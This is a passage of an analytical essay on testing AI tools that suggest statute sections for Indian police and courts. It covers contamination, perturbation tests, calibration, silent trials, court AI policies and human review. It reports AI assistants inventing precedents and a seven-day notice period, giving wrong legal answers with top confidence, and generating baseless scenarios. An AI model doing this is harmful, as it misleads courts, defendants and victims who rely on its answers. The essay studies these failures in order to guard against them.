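A court or police force should check calibration and several other things before its staff rely on a tool. The tests below are ordered roughly from the easiest, which need only old cases, to those that need experts' time or live cases. The buyer can reject a tool that fails an early test without running the later ones. The buyer should write down the pass marks before seeing any results, and base them on the consequences of a missed or extra section in the intended use.

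| Test | False conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|
| Cases from a court left out of training | The tool will work here because it worked in the courts it learned from |
| Cases later than the training data | The tool will do as well next year as it did on past cases |
| Input of the kind the tool will receive | A good score on judgments carries over to complaints |
| Labels from several experts working independently | Agreeing with one lawyer, or with one court's citations, means being right |
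| Changing one fact at a time | A right answer comes from the facts that make it right |
| Scores for each statute and for the worst group | A good average means that no offence and no group does badly |
| Calibration and abstention | A confident answer is probably correct |
| Silent trial | Agreement with officers who saw the output shows accuracy |
| Monitoring, with a rule for withdrawal | A tool that passed once still works |

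### Another court and later cases

The held-out court test should leave the buyer's own court out of training. Scores by court, such as LeSICiN's, can't replace this test. The developer should also repeat the training, since chance affects the result. Niklaus and colleagues trained each Swiss model three times from different random starting points. Their civil-law models averaged 45.5% on penal cases with a standard deviation of 13.1 points, so a single run could easily have given 35% or 55%.

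Testing on later cases only requires sorting them by date. *How Much is a Human Right Worth?* (2026), which concerns compensation awards by the European Court of Human Rights, used the earliest 70% of judgments for training, the next 10% for choosing between models and the last 20% for testing. From the 2,897 test judgments, it also selected 1,000 whose mix resembles that of the earlier judgments. If a tool's performance drops on the full test set but not on the matched one, the mix of cases has probably changed. If it drops on both, the law or the court's practice may have changed.

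Choosing test cases at random can make a tool's confidence look more accurate than it is. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) tested three models that predict clicks on advertisements. On randomly chosen data, their calibration error was only 55%, 55% and 74% of what it was on the next day's data. With a different starting date, the figures were 52%, 96% and 117%, so the effect varies. Criminal cases change more slowly than clicks, but checking a tool's confidence on later cases takes almost no extra work.

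### Cases that a model may have seen

With a language model, the buyer often can't tell which cases were in its training data. Indian judgments are on public websites, and a model trained on one may reproduce memorised sections instead of working them out. Researchers call this contamination. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes it as widespread and warns that other websites quickly copy new test sets. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found in early experiments that models had memorised Strasbourg cases, especially much-discussed ones, and therefore used 30 recent cases.

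Companies rarely disclose what their models were trained on, so the available checks are indirect. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026) compared accuracy on older decisions, which the models could have read, with accuracy on newer ones, and found no advantage for the older decisions. But only two of its models had published training cutoffs early enough that every 2025 decision was new to them, and the paper says the comparison does not rule out memorisation.

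Another check is to disguise the cases, to see whether a model needs to recognise them. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) used 406 questions in which a model picks, from five options, the legal ruling that a cited American case stands for. Given only the citation, Gemini 3.8 Flash was right 74.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, so it had clearly learned much of the case law. But the models didn't need to recognise the cases, because scores barely changed when the researchers replaced the case names and citations with invented ones. The score for pplx-decider, for example, went from 90.1% to 89.4%.

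To do the same with Bhimanna, a buyer could give the model only the parties' names and the year and ask for the sections. If the output is "302 with 34", the judgment was probably in the model's training data. The buyer would then change the names, dates and places in the full facts and check whether the score falls.

Testing on new cases avoids contamination for a while. *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) creates artificial tax cases, partly for this reason and partly because human annotation is expensive. *ChJGBench* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese judgments, can't rule out contamination, but its developers can rerun their sampling program as courts publish new decisions. Police forces' own unpublished complaints are a better source of test cases, provided the contract stops the vendor from keeping them or training on them.

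### Real complaints and independent labels

A police tool should be tested on several hundred consecutive complaints, in whatever language and condition they arrive. Research datasets are much tidier. Paul and colleagues collected about 30,000 forum conversations for ILSIC and kept 8,127. They dropped questions that were not in English, questions that already named a statute, and questions for which no lawyer cited one. Their final filter required at least three questions for every statute. Police can't filter complaints like this. They also hear from people whose problem is not a crime, for whom the correct list of sections is empty. ILSIC has no such cases, so testing on it can't measure how often a tool would wrongly label a civil dispute as an offence.

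At least three experts should then label each complaint without seeing the tool's answer or each other's, because the expert's lists for ILSIC had so little in common with the forum's. A section could count as correct if at least two experts list it, and sections that only one lists could be counted separately.

With several experts, the buyer can also score each one against the others and compare the tool with their average. A tool with an F1 of 0.65 is close to what a lawyer would achieve if the experts average 0.70, but well below it if they average 0.95.

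### Changing one fact at a time

A tool can score well by picking up on words that often accompany a section. A perturbation test checks for this by changing one detail and comparing the two answers. If the detail matters in law, the answer should change in the right way. If it doesn't, the answer should stay the same. These are some possible changes to the Bhimanna facts:

| Change | Expected effect on the answer |
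|---|---|
| Six attackers with a common purpose instead of three | Add the rioting sections, 147 and 148 |
| The victim survives | Attempted murder (307) replaces murder (302) |
| The attack happens in November 2024 | BNS sections replace the IPC ones |
| The attack happens in the morning | None |
| Everyone has a different name | None |

*Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of this kind for Chinese criminal law. The test has 8,000 pairs of short cases, each pair made up of an original and an altered version, with the statutes that apply to each version. One alteration adds a go-between to a bribery case and has a suspect surrender to the police, so the answer should then include Article 67, on surrender.

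They also built LexGuard to do better on such tests. It prompts a language model for facts and statutes, once from the prosecution's side and once from the defence's. A logic program, Z3, then checks the facts against statutes that a language model has rewritten as formal conditions, and drops any statute whose conditions they don't meet. For a man who sold 2 grams of methamphetamine, for example, Z3 rejects the clauses for large and medium quantities and keeps the one for small quantities, which carries a maximum of three years in prison.

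All the systems in the comparison used GPT-5.2. The last column covers a separate test in which the system had to pick the applicable articles from a group of similar ones.

| System | Average score after the change | Exactly right after the change | Exactly right among similar articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 0.72 | 69.1% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning steps in the prompt | 0.73 | 70.8% | 55.8% |
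| GPT-5.2 with worked examples in the prompt | 0.74 | 73.6% | 62.5% |
| LexGuard | 0.81 | 77.0% | 88.7% |

On unaltered cases, LexGuard's lead was smaller. For the articles that define offences, its F1 was 79.0% on one collection of Chinese judgments, compared with 75.5% for GPT-5.2 alone. On a second collection, which lists the statutes for each suspect separately, the scores were 78.1% and 76.5%.

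LexGuard's lead over GPT-5.2 alone on altered cases may not be real. The published breakdown by type of change covers only 296 of the 8,000 pairs. LexGuard returned a usable answer for about 261 of them, and the scores leave out the rest. The breakdown averages 0.81, the same as the headline score, so the headline score was probably calculated from those 261 answers. If the other 35 or so counted as zero, LexGuard would score about 0.71, slightly below GPT-5.2 alone, though GPT-5.2 may also have had failures. A buyer should insist that failures count as errors, because an officer who gets no answer still has to find the sections.

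The result for similar articles is also less reliable than it looks. The published percentages imply that LexGuard and the other systems were scored on different numbers of cases. In 11 of the groups, LexGuard was scored on only three or four cases per group, and in three of those groups, including smuggling, it got none right.

LexGuard did worst when the change concerned a suspect's state of mind or role in the crime. It then scored 51.2% on offence articles, though this comes from only about 20 answers. A similar weakness would be serious in India, where whether a killing is murder or culpable homicide often depends on what the attacker intended.

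There is less evidence on how systems respond to changes in a case that should not affect the answer. Chen, Cai and colleagues include the defendant's sex, ethnicity and wealth among such changes, but their main results on consistency come from cases with misleading material added to the input. All four systems changed their answers in most of those cases, though LexGuard did so less often than the others. A buyer would still have to test on its own cases how a party's identity affects the answers.

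### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a tool has a recall of $p$ for one section, and the test includes $n$ cases in which that section applies. The 95% margin of error for the measured recall is about $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. To estimate a recall of 90% to within 5 points, the test therefore needs

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1}{0.05^2} \approx 138$$

cases. Only cases in which the section applies count towards the 138. If it applies in 2% of complaints, a random sample would have to contain about 6,900 of them, and if it applies in one complaint in a thousand, 138,000. Even then, a measured recall of 90% only shows that the true figure is probably above 85%.

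Existing test sets have far fewer than 138 cases for most statutes. The ILSIC-Lay test set has 836 questions with an average of 2.40 correct statutes each, or about 2,000 labels for 358 statutes. That is fewer than six labels per statute on average, and at most 14 statutes could have 138. If a tool found a statute in all six of its test cases, its true recall for that statute could still be as low as 61%.

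Courts can't certify rare statutes one by one, but they could pool the cases. Twenty rare sections with seven cases each make 140 cases, enough for a reasonable estimate of their combined recall. But if the tool found 19 of the sections every time and never found the twentieth, the pooled recall would be 95%. A high pooled recall therefore doesn't show that the tool is reliable for every section, though a low one is still a warning.

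The court could instead exclude rare statutes from the tool. This would be misleading unless staff know which statutes are missing and the evaluation still counts them as misses. An officer who doesn't know that a section was excluded may take its absence from the list as a sign that it doesn't apply.

A tool can send cases with a rare statute to a person only if it first detects that they involve one. If it classifies an acid attack as an ordinary assault, it won't pass the case on. A workable approach is to have the tool suggest only the sections it has been certified for, while a person checks every case for the others. This reduces the time saved, but I see no way to avoid that with so few test cases.

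#### The worst group

Average scores can also hide poor results for a region, language or type of case. Niklaus and colleagues added machine-translated cases to the training data of their model for all Swiss regions. The average score rose from 69.9% to 70.3%, but the score for appeals from federal authorities, already the lowest, fell from 64.2% to 63.8%. Both changes are tiny, but a buyer who looked only at the average would have missed the drop.

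An evaluation that reports scores for small groups should also give the number of cases in each. On ILSIC-Lay, models scored about 0.6 on tax questions and about 0.4 on neighbouring categories. Paul and colleagues attribute the difference to overlap with the training data, which includes five of the six tax statutes in the test set. But the training data includes 350 of all 358 test statutes, so overlap can't explain the higher tax score. With only six statutes, that score may reflect one or two easy ones.

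### Confidence and abstention

If a tool's confidence is reliable, it can answer the easy cases and pass the others to a person. To check its reliability, the buyer groups the answers by stated confidence and compares each group's confidence with the share of its answers that were right. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that answers with higher stated confidence were more often correct. But the models' stated confidence averaged 88%, and they tended to be overconfident on some tasks, including logical reasoning.

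*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested three consumer assistants on 60 scenarios in Indian contract law, asking for a verdict and a confidence score from 1 to 10. Meta AI gave a wrong verdict with a confidence of at least 9 in 31.7% of the scenarios, Perplexity in 15.0% and ChatGPT in 6.7%. If a person had reviewed only the answers scored below 9, all these errors would have been missed. The prompt required a definite verdict from a "Senior Jurist", which may have raised the confidence scores.

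*Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026) tested abstention on 1,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Saka is affiliated with JudicialMind, apparently a legal AI vendor. The task was to predict whether the court found any violation, which is simpler than naming statutes. On a balanced sample of 200 cases, Claude Opus 4.8's stated probabilities were off by an average of 16 points and GPT-5.5's by 21.

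A more mathematical method made this worse. It treated each paragraph of the facts as separate evidence and combined the scores with the share of violations in the training data, 89.8%. A paragraph that the model scored at 0.70 counted as evidence against a violation, because 0.70 is below 0.898. In a case about a father whose paternity claim the national courts had rejected as too late, Opus gave a violation a probability of 0.70. The method lowered that to 0.12, but the court did find a violation. A statute tool could go wrong in a similar way if it relied on how often a section applied in another court.

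Saka's final system abstained whenever it couldn't meet a strict accuracy target. It used word counts, not a language model, to score the facts. The figures below are per 1,000 cases:

| Version | Answered | Wrong among those | Passed to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 291 | about 40 | 709 |
| After tuning | 140 | about 5 | 860 |

The tuned version was right in 96.8% of the cases it answered, but it answered few cases. Always predicting a violation would be right in 89.8% of all cases.

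In 46% of Saka's random splits, the system also missed its accuracy target for the rare outcome, where the court found no violation. Saka suggests using a larger set of cases, but this helps only if the set includes more cases with that outcome. The failure rate was the same with 1,000 cases as with 200, probably because the balanced 200-case sample already contained 100 of the roughly 102 cases without a violation.

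#### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

Saka used conformal prediction, which sets thresholds from past cases. To set one for a section of a statute, a developer collects past cases in which that section applies and finds the score that about 90% of them reach. The tool then reports the section whenever a new case reaches that score. If the new cases resemble the old ones, the tool will report the section in at least 90% of the cases where it applies, on average. This guarantee may not hold in a different court or after an amendment, because the new cases may differ from the old ones.

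The guarantee is also less precise when there are fewer past cases. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) gives a formula by which the actual recall has a standard deviation of about 6.5 points with 19 such cases and 3 points with 99. For a rare section, the actual recall could therefore easily be 80% when the guarantee is 90%.

A tool can also reach 90% by listing almost everything. In a medical study, *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026), the predictions included the correct outcome close to 90% of the time, but 72.7% of them included both possible outcomes. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes a simple remedy, setting a maximum length for the list and counting anything longer as an abstention. The evaluation should report both how often the tool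 abstains and how often it is right.

How often a tool should abstain depends on the cost of a review, $c_{\text{rev}}$, and the cost of an uncaught error, $c_{\text{err}}$. Under Saka's rule, the tool should answer only when its confidence is above $1 - c_{\text{rev}}/c_{\text{err}}$. If an error costs 20 times as much as a review, its confidence must be above 95%. Few criminal cases with several sections would reach that threshold. For example, a system that finds each of four sections 90% of the time finds all four in only 66% of cases, if the misses are independent.

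### A silent trial

In a silent trial, the tool processes real complaints as they arrive, but nobody at the station sees its output. Officers choose the sections as usual. Experts later label a random sample of the complaints without seeing the tool's or the officers' choices, and the evaluators compare both sets of choices with the experts' labels.

Hiding the tool's output from the officers keeps the comparison fair. Suppose the tool is wrong in 30 of 100 cases, and officers working alone would have been right in all of them. If the officers see the tool's answers and accept half of the wrong ones, a comparison with their FIRs will show only 15 errors, because the FIRs will contain the other 15.

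The trial also measures how well the officers do without help. Even a recall of 75% could be useful if officers find 60% of the correct sections and the tool finds many of those they miss. If both miss the same sections, the tool adds little. Practical faults also appear at this stage, such as bad transcriptions, complaints without a date and answers that arrive after the officer has finished.

A silent trial can't show what officers will do once they see the suggestions. Finding that out requires a separate test in which officers use the tool.

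### After launch

A tool that passes its tests may later fail because parliament has amended a section, the vendor has replaced the model or the station has started taking complaints in another language. The relevant tests should be repeated after each such change. The police also need regular checks of the tool on a random sample of cases. Officers' corrections are a poor substitute because they include only the errors someone noticed.

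The rule for withdrawing the tool should be written down before launch, when nobody yet depends on it. Suppose the tool had 90% recall in testing, and each month experts check a sample in which 100 sections apply. The police could agree to switch it off after 18 or more misses in a month. If recall is still 90%, that would happen by chance in about 1% of months. If recall has fallen to 80%, the rule has a 73% chance of catching the drop in the first month and 93% within two.

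This rule covers only misses, so extra sections need their own limit. Some errors are also too serious to leave until a monthly count. One murder charge that nobody can explain should be enough to suspend the tool while someone investigates.

### Whether small courts can afford it

A small court might object that it can't afford this evaluation. Chen, Cai and colleagues report that LexGuard averages about 8 cents and 107 seconds per case, so running it on 1,000 cases would cost around $80. The main expense is labeling, which would take 500 hours if three experts each spent ten minutes on each of 1,000 complaints. A court with 300 cases a year that saved ten minutes on each would save 50 hours a year, so it would need ten years to recover the time spent on labeling.

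Courts can share most of the work. The BNS applies across India, so a state or national body could have one set of complaints labelled and use it to test every vendor's tool. The 500 hours come to ten per court if 50 courts split them. The body would have to keep the cases private and replace them regularly, or they would end up in training data. Vendors could pay for the testing, as long as they don't choose the cases or the experts.

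A shared test still can't show how a tool performs in a particular court, but the local test can be much smaller. A silent trial on 150 to 200 recent cases would be enough to detect a large drop in overall performance, though not to judge performance on individual statute sections. A court could also start with a use that needs less evidence, such as a checklist that lawyers consult after making their own list.

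If a court can't afford even that much testing, it has a reason not to buy the tool. When an untested system makes errors, they harm defendants and victims, who had no say in the purchase.

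## Whether human review catches the errors

Police forces and courts can respond to all these error rates by arguing that the tool's errors do no harm because a lawyer, officer or judge checks every result. Most official rules rely on the same idea. The argument holds only if the reviewer notices wrong statutes, notices missing ones, has time to look, forms a view independently of the tool, and can overrule it.

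### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act classes a system as high-risk if it is meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case. The reasons, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 61*, are the risks of bias, error and opacity. A tool that lists statute sections for a judge fits this description. The Act exempts some systems, but the European Commission says software for drafting small-claims decisions is not exempt, because it works so close to the decision itself.

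Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, according to INNOQ's *Article 14*. Overseers must be able to understand the system, intervene and override it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when one should check it. These requirements do not bind court tools yet, because the Digital Omnibus postponed their start to 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Article 14* page incorporates the changes made by this amending law.

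In July 2025, the Kerala High Court in India told its district judges never to use AI to arrive at findings, reliefs, orders or judgments, according to Bar and Bench's *In a first, Kerala High Court issues policy for use of AI*. Storyboard18's *No AI Verdicts* (2025) reports that courts must also log every use of AI, including the tool used and the checks that followed.

The Gujarat High Court released its own policy on 4 April 2026. *Gujarat High Court Bars Judges From Using Artificial Intelligence In Decision Making* (Prasad, 2026) describes it as a ban on AI in adjudication, but the full text, reproduced by TaxGuru, lets staff use AI to draw up a preliminary list of potentially relevant statutes. It forbids using AI to apply the law or interpret facts. A judge could presumably ask which provisions deal with acid attacks, but giving a tool the facts of a pending case and asking which sections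 apply looks much closer to the forbidden uses.

A national rule may follow. The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026) came out as a draft on 3 June. India's chief justice still called them a draft in a speech on 1 October, according to ETV Bharat's *AI May Support Judicial Process, But Can Never Replace Judges* (2026).

| Rule | Who reviews | What they review | When |
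|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (from December 2027) | People assigned to oversee the system | How the system works and what it produces | While it is in use |
| Kerala policy, 2025 | District judges and their staff | AI output, with a log of the checks | At each use |
| Gujarat policy, 2026 | A qualified officer | All AI output; provisions against the full text of the law | Before anyone acts on it, files it or publishes it |
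| Indian draft regulations, 2026 | The officer using the tool | Accuracy of the output, with reasonable care | Before using it |

Under the Indian draft, the officer responsible may skip the otherwise required check by recording reasons in writing, and the draft does not specify which reasons are good enough. Administrative tools need no individual checks if a court's AI office has certified them as reliable. If software sorted new cases by section to decide which judge hears them, a court might treat that as administration, and a wrong section could go unchecked.

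Other countries' rules differ mainly in who is responsible for catching errors. Mehta and Nayak (2026) compare several in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence In Indian Judiciary*. In Brazil, the National Council of Justice's Resolution 615/2025 requires human oversight according to risk, and a central platform called Sinapses audits the courts' AI systems nationwide. Singapore makes whoever submits AI-assisted material responsible for its accuracy. Under a 2023 UNESCO toolkit for judges, people affected by a decision should also be able to challenge it and ask for human review. That safeguard works only after a decision has been made, and only for people who realise that something went wrong.

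Two gaps matter for statute identification. First, the three Indian texts govern courts and their staff, so they do not cover police officers whose software suggests sections for an FIR, although Indian tools are furthest along in police use. Second, a duty to verify output covers only what the tool produced, so a reviewer can meet it without looking for sections the tool left out. Gujarat comes closest to addressing this second gap by saying that a preliminary list is no substitute for a comprehensive search.

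### Wrong citations that passed through court

Invented authorities are the easiest errors to catch, but some have still ended up in court orders. In *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao*, a property dispute in Andhra Pradesh, the trial court had sent an advocate to record the physical features of the site, and the defendants objected to the advocate's report. On 19 August 2025, the court dismissed the objections, relying on four precedents that AI had invented. The Federal's *Indian courts have an AI problem* lists the four precedents.

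The defendants went to the High Court, which noticed that the precedents did not exist. It recorded a word of caution but upheld the order, according to Law.asia. On 27 February 2026, the Supreme Court said that a decision based on fake judgments is not a mere error and may amount to misconduct, and it stopped the trial court from acting on the advocate's report for the time being (order in SCC Online's *AI-generated fake precedents*). At a later hearing, the judges said they did not want to prevent the use of AI, as Shrivastava reports.

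The first reviewer, a judge, missed the errors, and the second, the High Court, found them but left the result in place. The High Court may have thought the order was right on other grounds, as happens fairly often on appeal. But review doesn't make an error harmless if the order that relied on it still stands.

Officials outside the courts have made the same mistake. In August 2026, the Gujarat High Court dealt with a tax officer who admitted using AI to draft an order that cited non-existent and irrelevant judgments. The court warned that breaking the safeguards would count as contempt, according to Bar and Bench's *Gujarat High Court flags use of AI-generated case laws in tax orders*. Mehta and Nayak mention two other incidents from a white paper that the Supreme Court published in November 2025: an Income Tax Appellate Tribunal order recalled because of fictitious precedents, and an incident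 in a Karnataka trial court.

These incidents can't give a failure rate for human review, because nobody counts the fake citations that a lawyer or judge deletes before signing. They also concern judgments rather than statutes. They do show that a qualified person's signature is poor evidence that the person checked the citations.

A real section that doesn't apply is harder to catch, because the reviewer has to compare its conditions with the facts one by one. A reviewer who checks only the list of sections will also miss cases where the system chose the right statute for the wrong reason.

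### Three assistants and 380 students

The audit that John and colleagues published in August 2026 comes closer than other recent Indian research to studying both the AI and the person checking it. They based its 60 contract-law scenarios on known cases and removed names, dates and places. In early 2026, they put the scenarios to ChatGPT (running GPT-5.2), the free version of Perplexity, and Meta AI inside WhatsApp.

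Ten scenarios concerned specific performance, where a court orders someone to carry out a contract instead of paying damages. Judges used to have discretion over whether to make such orders, but a 2018 amendment made them the normal remedy, with exceptions.

| Area of law (10 scenarios each) | ChatGPT | Perplexity | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer and acceptance | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Capacity and consent | 10 | 8 | 8 |
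| Consideration and lawful object | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Discharge and restitution | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Damages and contract terms | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Specific performance and the 2018 amendment | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| All 60 | 53 (88%) | 46 (77%) | 41 (68%) |
| Wrong answers given with confidence of 9 or 10 | 4 of 7 | 9 of 14 | 19 of 19 |

The assistants got 50% to 70% right on the amended law. Each got only one fewer answer right there than on damages, and with ten scenarios per area, that difference could be chance. John and colleagues describe a steep fall, which is more than the table supports, and suspect that the many judgments from before 2018 outweigh the new rule.

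The last row matters more for reviewers because all of Meta AI's wrong answers came with a confidence of at least 9 out of 10, so users could not have caught any of them by checking for low scores.

In one scenario, a seller breaks a contract, and the buyer immediately pays someone else to complete it, then sues the seller for the cost. The amended law allows this only after written notice of at least 30 days, but Perplexity made up a seven-day period. A reviewer who confirmed only that the Act covers hiring a substitute would have missed the error.

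Another scenario concerned whether the amendment applies to contracts made before it. The Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that it does not, but recalled that ruling in late 2024. Meta AI treated the question as settled, with a confidence of 10, which is a bad answer to give a lawyer even if the prompt encouraged it.

After the last scenario, Meta AI wrote 30 more scenarios of its own, each with a verdict, a legal authority and a high confidence score. They had no basis in Indian law but looked exactly like the real ones. Gujarat's policy warns staff that correct formatting is no evidence that a citation exists.

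#### What the students reported

The second part of the paper doesn't test whether students know when legal AI is wrong, although that question is also in the title. John and colleagues surveyed 380 law students about their experiences and habits, but never showed them an answer and asked whether it was right.

About 42% of the students said they had come across an invented case citation several times, 37% occasionally and 21% never. Just over half (52.6%) said they checked AI answers only "sometimes". Most (81.6%) knew that submitting invented cases can lead to contempt proceedings, but 71.1% had received no formal training in using AI ethically.

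Students who had come across several fake citations rated their checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had come across none. John and colleagues tentatively suggest that bad experiences make students check more. It is at least as plausible that students who check more find more fakes, since a student who never looks up a citation will never discover that it is fake. If so, some of the 80 students who reported no fakes had missed them.

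In the survey, nearly four in five students had recognised at least one invented case, so people can catch this kind of error. But the students were an informal sample and not yet lawyers, and the questions concerned fake cases rather than inapplicable statutes. John and colleagues leave the study of practising advocates and judges to future research.

A proper test would take little more effort. Researchers could give each participant 20 answers from the audit, half of them wrong, and ask which to accept. They would need to report the share of wrong answers and the share of right answers that participants reject, because someone who rejected all 20 would catch every error but be useless as a reviewer.

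### Noticing what is not on the list

A wrong section is in front of the reviewer, who can ask whether it fits. To notice a missing one, the reviewer has to think of it unprompted, which is the work that the tool was supposed to do. The effect is easy to calculate. Let $r$ be the tool's recall and $s$ the share of missed sections that the reviewer restores. If the reviewer never deletes a correct section, the final recall is

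$$R = r + (1-r)\,s.$$

Suppose 100 statute sections apply across a set of cases and the tool finds 70. The reviewer adds a fifth of the 30 it missed, or six, so together they find 76%. A lawyer who finds 80% when working alone would have done better without the tool.

| Share of missed sections restored | Final recall |
|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| One in five | 76% |
| One in three | 80% |
| One in two | 85% |
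| Four in five | 94% |

The last row shows what this lawyer would achieve if the list had no influence and the missed sections were no harder to spot than the others. The gap between 76% and 94% therefore arises because the list influences the lawyer, or because the tool misses the same sections that people overlook. Both probably happen. Rare sections are hard for the tool, and a lawyer who has never used a section is less likely to think of it.

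To match a lawyer with recall $h$, the reviewer must restore a share of at least

$$s^* = \frac{h-r}{1-r}.$$

If $h$ is 80% and $r$ is 70%, the reviewer must restore a third of the sections the tool missed. With AoS, which found 52.5% of the correct sections on ILSI, the share rises to 58%. With a tool that finds 88%, the top figure among the commercial models in the Thai test, the reviewer need not restore any. The 80% and the one-in-five rate are illustrative assumptions, and a buyer would have to measure both for its own staff.

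A reviewer can also make the list worse. If the same lawyer wrongly deletes 5% of the 70 correct sections, recall drops from 76% to 72.5%. Recall does not count wrong sections, though, and a careful reviewer may remove most of them. The reviewed list could then contain fewer wrong sections than the lawyer's own list but be less complete. In an FIR, that might spare the accused a baseless charge but also harm the victim by leaving out a justified one.

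### Time, independence and the power to overrule

Review time depends on the number of suggestions. LeSICiN's two settings give roughly 4 or 22 per case. If each takes two minutes to check, the reviewer needs about 8 or 44 minutes, plus any time spent looking for statutes the list missed. A quick look would not satisfy Gujarat's policy, which requires staff to compare each provision with the full text from an authoritative source.

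Thorough review conflicts with the main reason for buying the tool, which is to save time. The police in Andhra Pradesh, for example, expect software to cut the time they spend reviewing an investigation file. Once managers plan workloads around the shorter time, an officer who checks thoroughly falls behind. The Indian draft's exception could then become routine, with "urgent matter" recorded as the reason.

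Independence is the hardest of the five conditions to secure. Suppose a man has hit his neighbour with a stick, and the tool suggests attempted murder. An officer who reads the suggestion first will tend to look for signs that the man meant to kill, and may take a shout of "I'll finish you" as proof. An officer who starts from the complaint might read the same words as ordinary abuse.

The EU's AI Act tries to make overseers aware of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) doubt that this will be enough. They note that the Act puts the duty mainly on providers, the companies that build the systems, while the causes of automation bias include both the system's design and the setting in which people use it. A provider can put a warning on every screen, but it can't control how many complaints an officer must finish in a shift. Laux and Ruschemeier also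 think a duty of awareness would be hard to enforce in court, because it is hard to prove what a reviewer was thinking.

In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an expert objects that too many people treat human oversight as a cure-all. One reason for the objection is that reviewers often can't see how the model reached its result. For statutes, this is only partly right, because a lawyer can compare section 307 with the facts without knowing why the model chose it. The model's reasoning would help more with omissions, because it could show whether the model rejected a section or never considered it.

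Formally, reviewers have all the authority they need to correct the tool's errors. The draft regulations keep AI strictly subordinate to the judge and forbid officers to blame the tool for a plainly wrong decision. Gujarat's policy has a similar rule. These provisions remove one reason to go along with the tool, because accepting a bad suggestion doesn't protect an officer from blame.

People may still fail to use that power. The trial judge in Bhimanna could have added the missing charge of causing hurt but treated the police charge-sheet as a limit. If a judge can defer to a list from the police, a junior officer may well defer to a list from software that the whole force has adopted. The officer may also keep a suggested charge of attempted murder because dropping it could look like negligence if the attacker returns, whereas keeping it rarely gets anyone into trouble.

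### Four ways to organise the review

In one form of review, the officer or lawyer lists the sections that seem to apply before seeing the tool's list. If the person finds 80 of 100 applicable sections and the tool finds 70, the two lists together contain between 80 of them, if the tool finds nothing new, and all 100. They contain 94 if the tool's misses are unrelated to the person's. If the person then accepts half of the 14 new correct sections, the final recall is 87%. Recall won't fall below the person's own 80% unless they drop correct sections after seeing the tool's list.

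This design gives up most of the time the tool would save. It can also fail unnoticed if people list only two obvious sections and leave the rest to the tool. A police force could detect this by comparing these first lists with lists written before the tool was introduced.

**The tool shows the facts beside each legal element.** For PROSLEX, Adhikary and colleagues collected 7,450 passages that experts had marked as reasons for a section, between four and five per document. They paid 94 rupees (about a dollar) per document. A tool could likewise show the passages that support each suggestion, so that a reviewer sees the evidence without searching the file.

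Marking passages for a whole section isn't enough, however. The PROSLEX experts marked passages in Bhimanna as rioting, and the passages do describe violence by a group. The display works better when it has a row for every condition:

| Condition for rioting | Supporting facts in Bhimanna |
|---|---|
| At least five people | None; the facts name three attackers |
| A common unlawful aim | Yenkappa urged the other two to attack |
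| Force or violence by the group or a member | Axe blows to the head and right hand |

The empty first row is hard to overlook. But the tool fills in the table and can make mistakes, such as counting the two women who tried to save the victim as members of the group. A reviewer who would have questioned a bare section number may then trust a neat table. Reviewers should therefore see the original sentence, with a link to its place in the complaint. The table also doesn't help reviewers find sections that the tool never suggested.

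A second person reads the facts only to look for missing sections. A checklist helps. For a killing, it might cover threats to bystanders, trespass, injuries to others and shared liability. In Bhimanna, checking for threats to bystanders points to criminal intimidation, which the police and the PROSLEX experts all left out.

The second person should not see the first list until the end. EU law already applies this principle to certain biometric identification systems, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Doing this for every complaint would be expensive, but a police force could reserve it for offences where an omission does the most damage.

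Two independent lists also make it possible to estimate how many sections both missed, using a method biologists use to count animals. If the lists contain $n_1$ and $n_2$ correct sections and share $m$, the estimated total is $n_1 n_2/m$. Suppose that, over 100 cases, a lawyer finds 400 correct sections, the tool finds 350, and 300 are on both lists. The estimated total is about 467, and together they found 450, so about 17 are still missing. If the lawyer and the tool both overlook rare sections, the true total is higher, so a police force should treat the estimate as a minimum.

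Kerala and the Indian draft both require records, but the draft requires reasons only when an officer skips the check. It would be more useful to have the officer write one sentence on each accepted section, naming the fact that makes it apply, and one on each rejected suggestion. Writing "the accused aimed three axe blows at the head" takes a few seconds and forces the officer to find the fact.

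Officers' reasons can turn into stock phrases, especially if the tool offers an explanation they can copy. The records are still useful for audits because auditors can use them to calculate acceptance rates. If only 45% of a tool's suggestions are correct and officers accept 95%, then officers have approved at least 50 wrong suggestions out of every 100. Supervisors could also prepare training files with one wrong section added and one correct section removed, and count how many officers find each error.

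The first design is best for an FIR for a serious offence, because it limits the damage from a weak tool and doesn't depend on the reviewer resisting a suggestion. Adding a row for each legal condition would then help with the sections on which the two lists disagree. A separate search is worth doing when the tool is known to miss rare offences. Recording reasons improves the other three designs, but on its own it mostly documents what went wrong.

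### The case for assistance

People also make mistakes without software, as did the police in Bhimanna, the lawyers on the Indian legal forum and officers still used to IPC numbers. A tool that goes through every section of the new code each time could help with such mistakes, even if it is often wrong.

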